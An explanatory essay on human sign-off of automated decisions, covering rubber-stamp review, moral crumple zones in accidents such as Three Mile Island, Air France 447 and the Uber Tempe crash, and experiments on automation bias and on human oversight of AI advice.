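# Human sign-off without scrutiny: rubber stamps, moral crumple zones and accountability for automated decisions

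## What a human signature on a decision can be for

Organisations now use software to help decide who receives a welfare benefit, a loan, a job interview or a medical diagnosis. Many laws and internal rules require a person to approve the result before it takes effect, a practice known as keeping a "human in the loop". *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes this as the safeguard American policymakers now choose almost by default, and European Union law relies on it too. Critics object that the person approving often has no real chance to review anything. If they are right, the approval catches few errors or none, which raises the question of what else it provides.

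In an invented but ordinary case, software in a welfare office checks each claim for benefits and drafts a decision. Approvals go straight through, but the agency's rules require a named official to sign each refusal before it takes effect. The benefits officer who does this signs 420 refusals in a seven-hour day, one a minute without a break, and sends none of them back. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* lists benefits administration among the areas where American agencies increasingly use such systems. It warns that a reviewer can meet the formal requirement while lacking the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the output.

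The officer's signature is a *sign-off*, a named person's formal approval without which a decision does not take effect. *Scrutiny* is examination that could change the outcome, which requires the reviewer to have enough information, time and skill to judge the case, as well as the authority to reject the decision. An officer who has a whole day for each file but no power to send it back cannot change the outcome. Even with full power, she has nothing to examine if her screen shows only a name and the word "refuse". The officer in the welfare office plainly lacks time. A minute may be enough to compare two dates of birth, but not to read a medical report or telephone a claimant.

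A *rubber stamp* is a person or body that has the formal power to refuse but routinely approves without scrutiny. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) describe a clerk at a motor vehicle office who tells a driver that the insurance card must be on paper, without exception. The clerk is not a rubber stamp, because he or she has no authority to bend the rule and only communicates the result of a process in which nobody decides the individual case. The benefits officer is a rubber stamp because she does have the authority to send a file back.

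The *catch rate* is the share of wrong decisions put before a reviewer that the reviewer stops. Suppose 21 of the 420 refusals are wrong. The officer signs them all, so her catch rate is zero. Sending files back would not by itself show that she was examining them. If she returned one file in ten at random, unopened, she would return 42 and on average stop about two of the 21 errors, a catch rate of ten per cent with no scrutiny. Nobody can calculate a catch rate from the signed forms alone, since someone has to know independently which refusals were wrong.

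### Where the phrase comes from

Merriam-Webster's *Rubber-stamp* dates the noun "rubber stamp", for the hand-held device, to 1873, and the encyclopedia entry *Rubber Stamp* counts 4,000 manufacturers and dealers in the United States by 1892. Officials who had many routine papers to sign used stamps that reproduced their signature, so it could appear on a page they had never seen. The vocabulary page owad's *to rubber-stamp* traces the figurative use, for a thing or institution "whose power is formal but not real", to 1901. Political writers have since applied the phrase to ceremonial heads of state, to courts that rarely refuse government requests, and above all to parliaments that pass whatever the leadership proposes.

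People use "rubber stamp" both for a body that never examines what it approves and for one that could not refuse even if it did. The difference matters because more time might make the benefits officer a real reviewer, but it would not help the clerk at the motor vehicle office, who cannot refuse.

### Three arrangements of human review

Sign-off is only one way to place a person in an automated process. The welfare office could instead send refusals automatically while the officer monitors a screen and can halt a single letter or the whole batch. Or it could involve her only when a refused claimant complains. The arrangements differ in what happens if she does nothing. Under sign-off, a refusal has no effect until she signs it. Under monitoring, it takes effect unless she stops it, and under review on complaint, it has already taken effect before she sees the case.

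The terms for these arrangements are used inconsistently. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-in-command" approaches. Writers commonly use the first for a person who takes part in each decision and the second for a person who watches over the process. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses "in the loop" for anyone able to intervene in an individual decision, which includes some people who watch over the process. It also counts people who cannot do the job effectively, because the law regularly puts such people there. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) places a reviewer who acts only on request "out of the loop". The EU's Digital Services Act provides an example of review on complaint, since an online platform may remove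 a post automatically but needs appropriately qualified staff to handle the user's complaint (Schwemer and Koivisto, *A Warm Body in the Loop*, Verfassungsblog, 2025).

Review on complaint can look more effective than it is. Suppose the office sends out the same 21 wrong refusals without sign-off, four of the claimants complain, and the officer reverses three. Her catch rate is 75 per cent for the wrong refusals that reached her, but she has corrected only about 14 per cent of all 21. The 17 claimants who did not complain may not have known they could, or may have assumed the refusal was right.

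None of the three arrangements is best everywhere. The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist on human intervention (EDPS, 2026) recommends oversight in proportion to the risk, with more formal and fail-safe processes for decisions that could seriously affect people's rights and lighter ones for the rest. This does not settle what a person who has to sign everything is meant to achieve.

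### Five things the signature might do

Crootof and colleagues write that policymakers who insist on a human in the loop rarely say what purpose the human serves. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons, slowing a process down and preserving jobs, and note that several have nothing to do with accuracy. For the officer's signature, five functions matter most: stopping errors, making the people who prepare decisions more careful, identifying someone who must answer for the decision, giving someone the power to refuse, and leading people to accept the decision as legitimate.

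The obvious purpose of a signature is to stop errors. Crootof and colleagues divide this into three jobs, and each requires something different of the officer. If the software has misread a payslip, she needs to see the payslip. If it has correctly applied a rule to a case the rule wasn't written for, such as a claimant who missed an appointment because he was in hospital, she needs facts that may not be in the file and permission to depart from the rule. If it refuses one group of claimants more often than it should, she needs figures covering thousands of claims, because a single file is unlikely to show the problem.

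A signature might also improve decisions before they reach the officer's desk, because the engineers who configure the software, the clerks who enter the claims and the managers who set its thresholds may worry about getting caught. They will worry only if they believe that she could find a bad refusal and that finding one would cause them trouble. She would not have to read many files closely. If she picked seven of the day's 420 files at random, spent twenty minutes on each, and signed the rest at about forty seconds apiece, she would catch on average one error in sixty, even if she spotted every error in the seven. But nobody preparing the files would know which seven she was going to open. If the agency traced each error she found back to its source, that risk might be enough to change how they worked, depending on how serious the consequences were.

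A signature can also serve *accountability*, which means making people responsible for what they decide. One form of it is *answerability*, which means being required, and able, to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. A claimant's lawyer can see from the officer's name on the letter whom to ask. But unless the file contains reasons the officer can go back to and defend, she can truthfully answer only that the software recommended refusal and she signed. Crootof and colleagues hold that a human may legitimately bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision.

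Without those things she can still take the blame. This is *blame absorption*, which means bearing the consequences of a failure she could not have prevented or explained. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes the related argument that legal responsibility should depend on how each arrangement actually works, since the failures are often outside the human's control.

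The power to withhold a signature is separate from skill at checking decisions. If a claim cannot be refused without the officer's signature, no minister, programmer or contractor can cut off a claimant without her. To serve as this kind of check, she needs legal authority to withhold her signature, a guarantee that others cannot override her, and enough protection that she will not lose her job for using that authority. Formal authority may not be enough. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that operators may hesitate to override a system for fear of what happens if it later proves right. It also describes how the exams regulator Ofqual's external advisory group lacked even the formal power to change how Ofqual applied an algorithm to standardise British school grades in 2020.

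If an officer signs 420 routine refusals in a day, we still know little about what she would do if a minister ordered the office to refuse every claim from one town. She might sign those too, but her power to withhold her signature is valuable partly because she could use it in such a case. Even if nobody uses that power, this *latent veto* may change what others propose.

The last function concerns legitimacy. *Perceived legitimacy* is whether people accept a decision as rightful, and *normative legitimacy* is whether they have good reason to. Perceived legitimacy requires very little of the officer, because the claimant only has to see a name on the letter and believe that person considered the claim. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues use the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for systems in which a human only appears to decide, like the shutter click on a phone camera that has no shutter. They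 do not treat every concern with appearances as deceit. American judges, for example, must step down from a case if they merely appear partial, because that can damage people's faith in the courts.

Normative legitimacy is harder to supply. Crootof and colleagues report a strong argument from dignity, which holds that a human decision-maker shows respect for the person affected simply by being human. They find a weaker version perhaps more palatable. It holds that the human matters because of what she does, such as considering individual circumstances or letting the person contest the outcome. This officer does neither, so her signature adds no legitimacy under the weaker version. It might add some under the strong version, but it is hard to see much respect in a one-minute review in which she may not have read the claimant's name.

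### Why a zero catch rate leaves four questions open

The officer has failed to stop errors, but her signature could still serve other useful functions. Those depend on what the people preparing the files expect of her, whether she must explain herself to anyone, whether her refusal would stand, and what claimants believe and have reason to believe.

How many errors an official catches does not determine how answerable she is. An anonymous checker might stop 19 of the 21 wrong refusals, a catch rate of about 90 per cent, though her name appears nowhere and no claimant can ask her anything. A head of department might sign the day's refusals as a single batch, unread, with a catch rate of zero. She would still be far more answerable than the checker if she appeared every month before a parliamentary committee that could end her career, and had staff who could reconstruct the reasons for any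 decision the committee picked.

The functions overlap, so it matters *why* the catch rate is zero. If the officer has no time, she cannot examine the files and will struggle to explain them afterwards, but she can still refuse. If she has no authority, she cannot stop an error or block an abuse, and once her colleagues find out, they have less reason to be careful. If there are no errors to catch, the rate is undefined rather than zero and cannot be used to judge her.

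One could reply that the point of a human signature is to protect people from bad decisions, and that any other benefit is a poor substitute. The EDPS comes close to this view when it defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, not a formality or symbolic gesture. The officer's signature fails that test. Crootof and colleagues argue more broadly that a regulator may want a human present to serve other values, even if performance suffers somewhat. European lawmakers also seem to have wanted more than accuracy. Lazcoz and de Hert find two grounds for human intervention in the preparatory work for the EU's 1995 data protection directive: letting people contest decisions about them, and keeping organisations responsible for decisions they hand to machines.

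The broader view is the better starting point, but it is open to abuse. An agency that introduced sign-off to stop errors, and then found that it stopped none, could claim that the signature had always been for accountability. That defence works only if the officer can explain the refusals to someone with power over her. Otherwise, the signature may serve only as proof that the agency has done something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues call this a "stand-in" role and suspect that many humans in the loop currently play it.

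A signature that serves one function well can also make its failure at another worse. If claimants trust the signed letter, fewer will complain, and the 21 wrong refusals are less likely to be discovered. Crootof and colleagues cite the scholar Ben Green, who argues more broadly that requirements for human oversight often legitimise a government's use of faulty algorithms without fixing the faults.

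## The moral crumple zone: blame without control

If one of the benefits officer's 420 daily refusals left a claimant destitute, she would be easy to blame, because her name is on the letter and she had the power to send the file back. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this position after the front of a car, which is built to crumple in a crash and absorb the force that would otherwise reach the people inside. Elish argues that an operator can absorb the blame for a failed system in much the same way. But a moral crumple zone protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest person.

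Moral crumple zones arise because automation spreads control among operators, programmers, managers and regulators, most of whom are absent when something goes wrong, while responsibility tends to stay with whoever is at the controls. Elish's clearest example is a United States aviation rule, unchanged for decades, that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. Courts have consistently upheld the rule, although software now does most of the flying.

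Elish insists that a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat. A manager who blames a junior colleague for his own mistake chooses her as a scapegoat, and he could have chosen someone else. A crumple zone can form without anyone choosing whom to blame, because the structure of the system places an operator where its failures will look like hers. Blaming her leaves the technology looking sound. Having an honest manager therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the next operator will be in the same position.

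Most of the people Elish discusses monitor a machine and step in when it fails, whereas the benefits officer approves each decision beforehand. One of her examples does involve sign-off, however. In 2015 Tesla proposed requiring drivers to click the turn signal to approve each automatic lane change before the car made it. The driver would therefore have authorised any lane change that went wrong.

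### Three Mile Island, Air France 447 and Therac-25

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, began with a clogged pipe. At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear it accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's main cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, and backup systems started. Then a relief valve opened to release pressure and stuck, so cooling water drained away. Some of the backup pipes were useless because a worker had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed the position of those valves.

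The operators also had no gauge that directly showed the level of cooling water. They had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. With alarms going off, they concluded that there was too much water in the system and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the core melted.

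Two weeks later the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects to ending the explanation there. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. The commission's claim about the operators may well be true, but it is also plausible that the accident would have been minor if the plant had had the missing gauge, because the operators would probably have left the pumps on.

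Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. In normal flight the Airbus's computers override any command that would cause a stall, in which the wings meet the air too steeply to keep the plane up. That night ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without a reliable speed reading the autopilot could not work, and the plane switched to a mode in which the pilots had control but no protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, causing a stall, which pilots correct by pushing the nose down.

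The aircraft's design made the mistake harder to notice. The two pilots' control sticks did not move together, so neither pilot knew that one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. When the wings' angle to the oncoming air reached 41 degrees, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze. Airbus already knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

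French investigators listed several causes, including the pilots' training and the way the systems gave feedback. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control". Elish attributes this focus on the pilots partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot is considered to be working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Certification doesn't cover the handover itself, even though research has long shown that people perform badly when they must suddenly take charge in an emergency. If the software meets its specification and the handover still goes wrong, only the pilot appears to have failed.

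How much control the pilots had is debatable. Elish herself writes that they should have had the knowledge and time to recover from the stall. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers in Airbus aircraft, where pilots do more monitoring than flying, and their cockpit was giving them misleading signals. They still had the authority to fly the plane, but automation had weakened some of the skills they needed.

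Elish offers a counter-case in the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed patients in six known accidents in the 1980s. When a technician quickly entered a particular incorrect sequence of commands, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error indicating that it had not, so the technician would deliver another. Investigators traced the fault to the software, the manufacturer faced numerous lawsuits, and the *New York Times* attributed one fatal dose to a "Computer Mistake" in a 1986 headline. Nobody treated the technicians as the main culprits, even though their typing had triggered the fault.

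Elish uses this contrast to identify when she expects a crumple zone to form. One condition is a highly publicised accident that reporters have to explain at once. The Therac-25 overdoses became public almost two years after the first, by which time inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. The operator's position also matters. The Therac-25 technicians could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only from patients' reports of pain. The staff at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447 knew that something was wrong but lacked the information, authority or practice to fix it. This suggests that an operator who can see part of a problem may be more exposed to blame than one who can see none of it.

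Elish also looks at whether the system did what its designers intended. The Therac-25 did not, so there was an obvious defect. At Three Mile Island and on Flight 447, much of the automation worked as designed, yet accidents still happened. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies the study of industrial disasters to AI, says many accidents occur even when every component meets its specification, because the danger lies in how the components and people interact. An investigator who looks only for a broken part will then find none, and may blame the operator.

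These conditions are plausible, but three accidents are weak evidence for them. The Therac-25 case differs from the other two in its publicity, what the operators knew and the kind of failure, so the comparison cannot show which difference protected the technicians from blame. Elish also chose her cases to explain a concept, not to measure how often it applies.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*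 (2019).

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at various moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path.

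With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the car detected an emergency. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they had programmed it to wait one second before braking, while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car did not alert Vasquez when that second began. By the time it ended, the car could have avoided the collision only by braking harder than Uber's limit allowed, and the engineers had not designed the software to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, as the software began to slow the car gradually.

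The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled it whenever the experimental software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber also told the NTSB its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

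Vasquez could not have known what the software was doing in those last seconds, but her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alarm. Her phone records showed she was streaming a television programme. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and did not look up until about one second before it. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's control tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction in the last 19 minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

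According to the NTSB, Uber also contributed to the crash by assessing the risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about *automation complacency*, the loss of vigilance that sets in when a machine usually works. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had previously put two operators in each car but had cut this to one, which gave the remaining operator more to do and left no one else watching. The company could have checked recordings of how operators behaved, but rarely did.

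Within days of the crash, Elish recounts, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and left open the possibility of charging the driver. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge the company, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at work messages on a company phone, and that a crash had been only a matter of time once Uber sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

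Only Vasquez was convicted of a crime, but the company also faced consequences. Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and Uber withdrew its self-driving cars from the state. It changed the software, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

This makes Tempe a harder case for Elish's concept than Three Mile Island. Vasquez was not powerless, since she had a clear task, a brake pedal and, if she had been watching, probably enough time. Yet the NTSB called her prolonged distraction a *typical* effect of automation complacency, so Uber should have expected that some operators would stop watching. She neglected her job, and Uber had made that neglect likely and its consequences worse. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, but that does not clear Uber, since prosecutors may decline a case because they doubt they can prove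 a crime.

### How overseers and juries divide responsibility

Elish's evidence about blame comes largely from press coverage. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to test whether overseers themselves feel less responsible when software narrows their choices. The 274 participants watched ten short videos of a delivery drone in difficulty, for example in bad weather. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the available ones. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the six listed actions available and greyed out any others as unsafe. In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their own moral responsibility, and that of the AI and its developer, on a seven-point scale.

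Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt they had understood less and contributed less to the crash. Cutting the choice from six actions to four or two made no significant difference, so the effect came from having no choice at all. The findings on the AI are less clear, because the abstract reports no change in how much responsibility participants assigned to it, but the results section reports a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups. Ratings of the developer did not change.

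The benefits officer is in almost the same position as the one-action group, since she can accept or reject what the software proposes. Participants rejected every option offered in about three per cent of decisions in the one-action group, and in fewer than two per cent across all groups. Faas and colleagues suggest that rejections were rare because rejecting could not save the drone. Sending a file back can save a claimant from a wrong refusal, so the officer's choice is more meaningful, at least in principle. The restriction also led the one-action group to make better decisions than the others, because the AI always left the correct action available until the final, rigged flight. An overseer whose software is usually right may therefore perform well while feeling little responsibility for the outcome.

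The participants were recruited online, most had no experience of drones, and nobody was hurt when they failed. The experiment also measured how responsible they felt, not how responsible an employer, a newspaper or a court would hold them. If the finding applies in real workplaces, an agency's officer could sign a decision without feeling responsible for it, and the public could still hold her fully responsible afterwards.

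A Florida jury had to quantify how blame was divided between a driver and Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault, Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reported.

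In August 2025 the jury disagreed, finding McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla owed more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The judge had allowed the case to go to trial partly because a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective for working on roads it was not designed to handle, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In Elish's cases, such design decisions were overlooked once attention turned to the operator, whereas this jury weighed one alongside an obvious lapse by the driver.

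The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, but Tesla has asked a federal appeals court to vacate it. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports the company's argument that McGee's recklessness, not any defect in the car, caused the crash. *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) gives a business-friendly reading of the 67 per cent figure, contending that punishing Tesla has no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee had been misled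 about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash, according to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026).

Even if the verdict is overturned, it shows that a jury will not always let a driver's mistake excuse the manufacturer. It does not refute Elish, who never claimed that crumple zones form every time. It also came more than six years after the crash, when lawyers had had time to examine how Autopilot worked, which fits her view that hasty explanations favour the technology. A civil verdict against a manufacturer does not protect drivers from prosecution. According to NHPR, California prosecutors charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022 over a 2019 crash that killed two people while the car was on Autopilot.

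### Telling a crumple zone from neglect

Elish sometimes describes a crumple zone as blame for an accident "not entirely" in the operator's control. Almost every accident fits that description, including one in which a drunk driver hits a car whose brake lights have failed. To be useful, the concept must let us show that some cases are not crumple zones.

The most direct way to judge whether an operator had real control is to ask what other competent operators would have done with the same information, training, workload and time. If most of them would have prevented the harm, the operator had control and failed to use it. Another operator at Three Mile Island who saw the same full tank could easily have switched off the same pumps. In Tempe, almost any driver watching the road might have braked, but it is unclear how many would still have been watching after 73 loops of the same route. Uber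 filmed its operators, so the recordings could help to answer this. If nearly all of them kept their eyes on the road, Vasquez's lapse was her own. If many spent a third of the drive looking down, Uber's system did not work with ordinary people operating it.

Whether a case is a moral crumple zone also depends on where the blame went. The Therac-25 technicians had very little control, but they were not a crumple zone, because the blame reached the manufacturer. The concept also doesn't apply if designers and managers answer for their share of the failure alongside the operator. The Florida verdict comes close to this, but nobody has independently measured how much control McGee and Tesla each had, so the 67 per cent could be too high or too low.

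An operator who is at fault can still serve as a crumple zone if her fault becomes a reason to stop looking at anyone else's. The term fairly describes the criminal case over the Tempe crash, which held only the operator responsible. It describes the safety investigation poorly, because the NTSB exposed faults in Uber's software and supervision, and Uber changed both.

Whether the benefits officer is to blame would depend on facts that her signature does not show. She would be to blame, whatever the software had done, if she had twenty minutes for each file and signed without opening it. But if a manager's quota left her one minute per file, and colleagues working at the same pace missed the same errors, dismissing her would not protect the next claimant.

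## Why reviewers approve what they should refuse

The officer's colleagues would probably miss the same errors, because most of the reasons a one-minute review fails have little to do with the reviewer. One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors who use diagnostic software, according to the 2026 medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Under the EU's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems are expected to stay aware of this bias.

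Automation bias can lead to an *error of commission*, doing the wrong thing because the machine recommended it, or an *error of omission*, failing to do something necessary because the machine gave no prompt. An officer makes an error of commission if the software has misread a payslip and she signs the refusal with the payslip open in front of her. She makes an error of omission if the software normally puts a warning on files that lack a medical report, the warning fails to appear, and she therefore doesn't check for the report. Telling her to be sceptical of the software does less to prevent errors of omission, because her screen shows nothing to be sceptical about.

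### How scrutiny wears away

An ordinary office can wear scrutiny down without anyone intending it.

At present, one in twenty of the officer's refusals is wrong. If the agency improved the software until only one refusal a day was wrong, claimants would be much better off, but the officer would have to stay alert through 419 sound refusals to catch the wrong one. That encourages the automation complacency that the NTSB described after the Tempe crash.

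It may even be sensible for her to defer. Suppose she misjudges one file in twenty when she has a minute for each. If she judged every file independently of the improved software, she would object to about 21 refusals that were right and at most one that was wrong, so each objection would have only about a one in twenty-two chance of being correct. An officer who noticed this would learn to doubt herself whenever she disagreed with the software, even when she was right.

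More time would improve her judgement, but at seven minutes a file the agency would need seven officers to do the work of one. It may have bought the software to save on that kind of labour.

The officer also relies on the software for her information about the case. If it has misread a payslip, the summary on her screen shows the same wrong figure, which is consistent with the refusal, so she has no reason to open the original payslip.

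Her skill may also fade, as it did for the pilots of Flight 447, and her newer colleagues may never have decided a claim from scratch. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) warn that long reliance on accurate AI may similarly erode doctors' diagnostic skills and confidence, although their experiment was too short to test this.

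Finally, a reviewer can sign a file with one click, but sending it back means writing down her reasons, falling behind on the day's quota and perhaps arguing with a manager. Signing a wrong refusal hurts her only if the claimant complains and somebody traces the error to her. She may send files back anyway because she cares about the claimants, but the office is relying on her to act against her own interests.

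### A heart-sound AI that got steadily worse

Earlier experiments had shown that experts follow bad advice from a machine they trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82 per cent to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

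Schlicker and colleagues asked 18 final-year medical students and 30 doctors to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI that became less accurate as the study went on. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but had edited its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. During the last ten, the image of the sound on the screen came from a different recording, which gave participants an extra clue that something had broken.

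Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half had to classify the recording first, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. Psychologists call this second procedure *cognitive forcing*. The researchers expected it to help, because a doctor who has already formed a view should find it easier to notice a bad recommendation.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block of ten recordings to 58 per cent in the last. All of the AI's answers in the last block were wrong, so participants caught 58 per cent of its errors. They were not rubber-stamping its answers, but tossing a coin would have caught 50 per cent on average.

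Cognitive forcing, which made participants judge the sound before seeing the AI's answer, did not help. In the last block, the final answers of these participants were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The answers they gave before seeing the AI's were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so they had often heard the sound correctly and then given up the right answer.

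The researchers tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Those who judged first became less confident in their initial answers as the experiment went on, although those answers were no worse. Trust in the AI fell more slowly. Participants had been told that the AI was 96 per cent accurate, so those who kept disagreeing with it could reasonably have concluded that they were the ones making mistakes, much like the benefits officer with the improved software. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes.

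The experiment does not show that judging first does harm. Each group had only 24 people, their scores in the last block varied widely, and the groups performed about equally well over the whole experiment. The researchers also cannot separate the effect of an AI that was always wrong from the effect of the mismatched images. Participants heard isolated recordings in a quiet room and could not examine a patient, which might have given them other reasons to doubt the AI. On the other hand, they had no queue of patients, and a real AI's faults might be much subtler than getting everything wrong.

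The experiment also shows that the value of a reviewer depends on the alternative. In the first block the AI alone would have scored 90 per cent, so human review made the results worse. In the later blocks the participants did better than the AI alone but worse than unassisted doctors. Whether a hospital should consider its doctors a good safeguard therefore depends on whether it would otherwise use the AI alone or doctors alone.

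### Overriding a biased system without correcting it

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that professionals often overrode an AI but still did not prevent its discrimination. The researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan.

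The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if they picked people who had done many sums or repaid generously. One group of professionals chose without help. Another received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

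The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time. The researchers call this *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias.

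Yet the discriminatory AI changed the outcome. Professionals choosing without AI help favoured women over men. With the fair AI this difference disappeared, but with the discriminatory AI they favoured men over women and Germans over Italians. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality, because the professionals' own preferences still influenced their choices.

The professionals often overrode recommendations, but this was not evidence of scrutiny. They did not target the discriminatory recommendations, and they sometimes used overrides to favour the kind of applicant they already preferred.

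Ignorance does not explain this. The researchers had told the professionals using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how many marks each applicant had gained or lost for being a man or a woman. But nobody had told them to correct the bias, and the experiment paid them for picking high performers rather than for being fair. That weakens the study as a test of whether people can correct a biased AI, but it is still a reasonable test of what they do when their pay depends on something other than fairness, as it does in many workplaces.

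Interviews with 13 of the participants showed that they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers both guidance and feedback, including data on their own possible biases.

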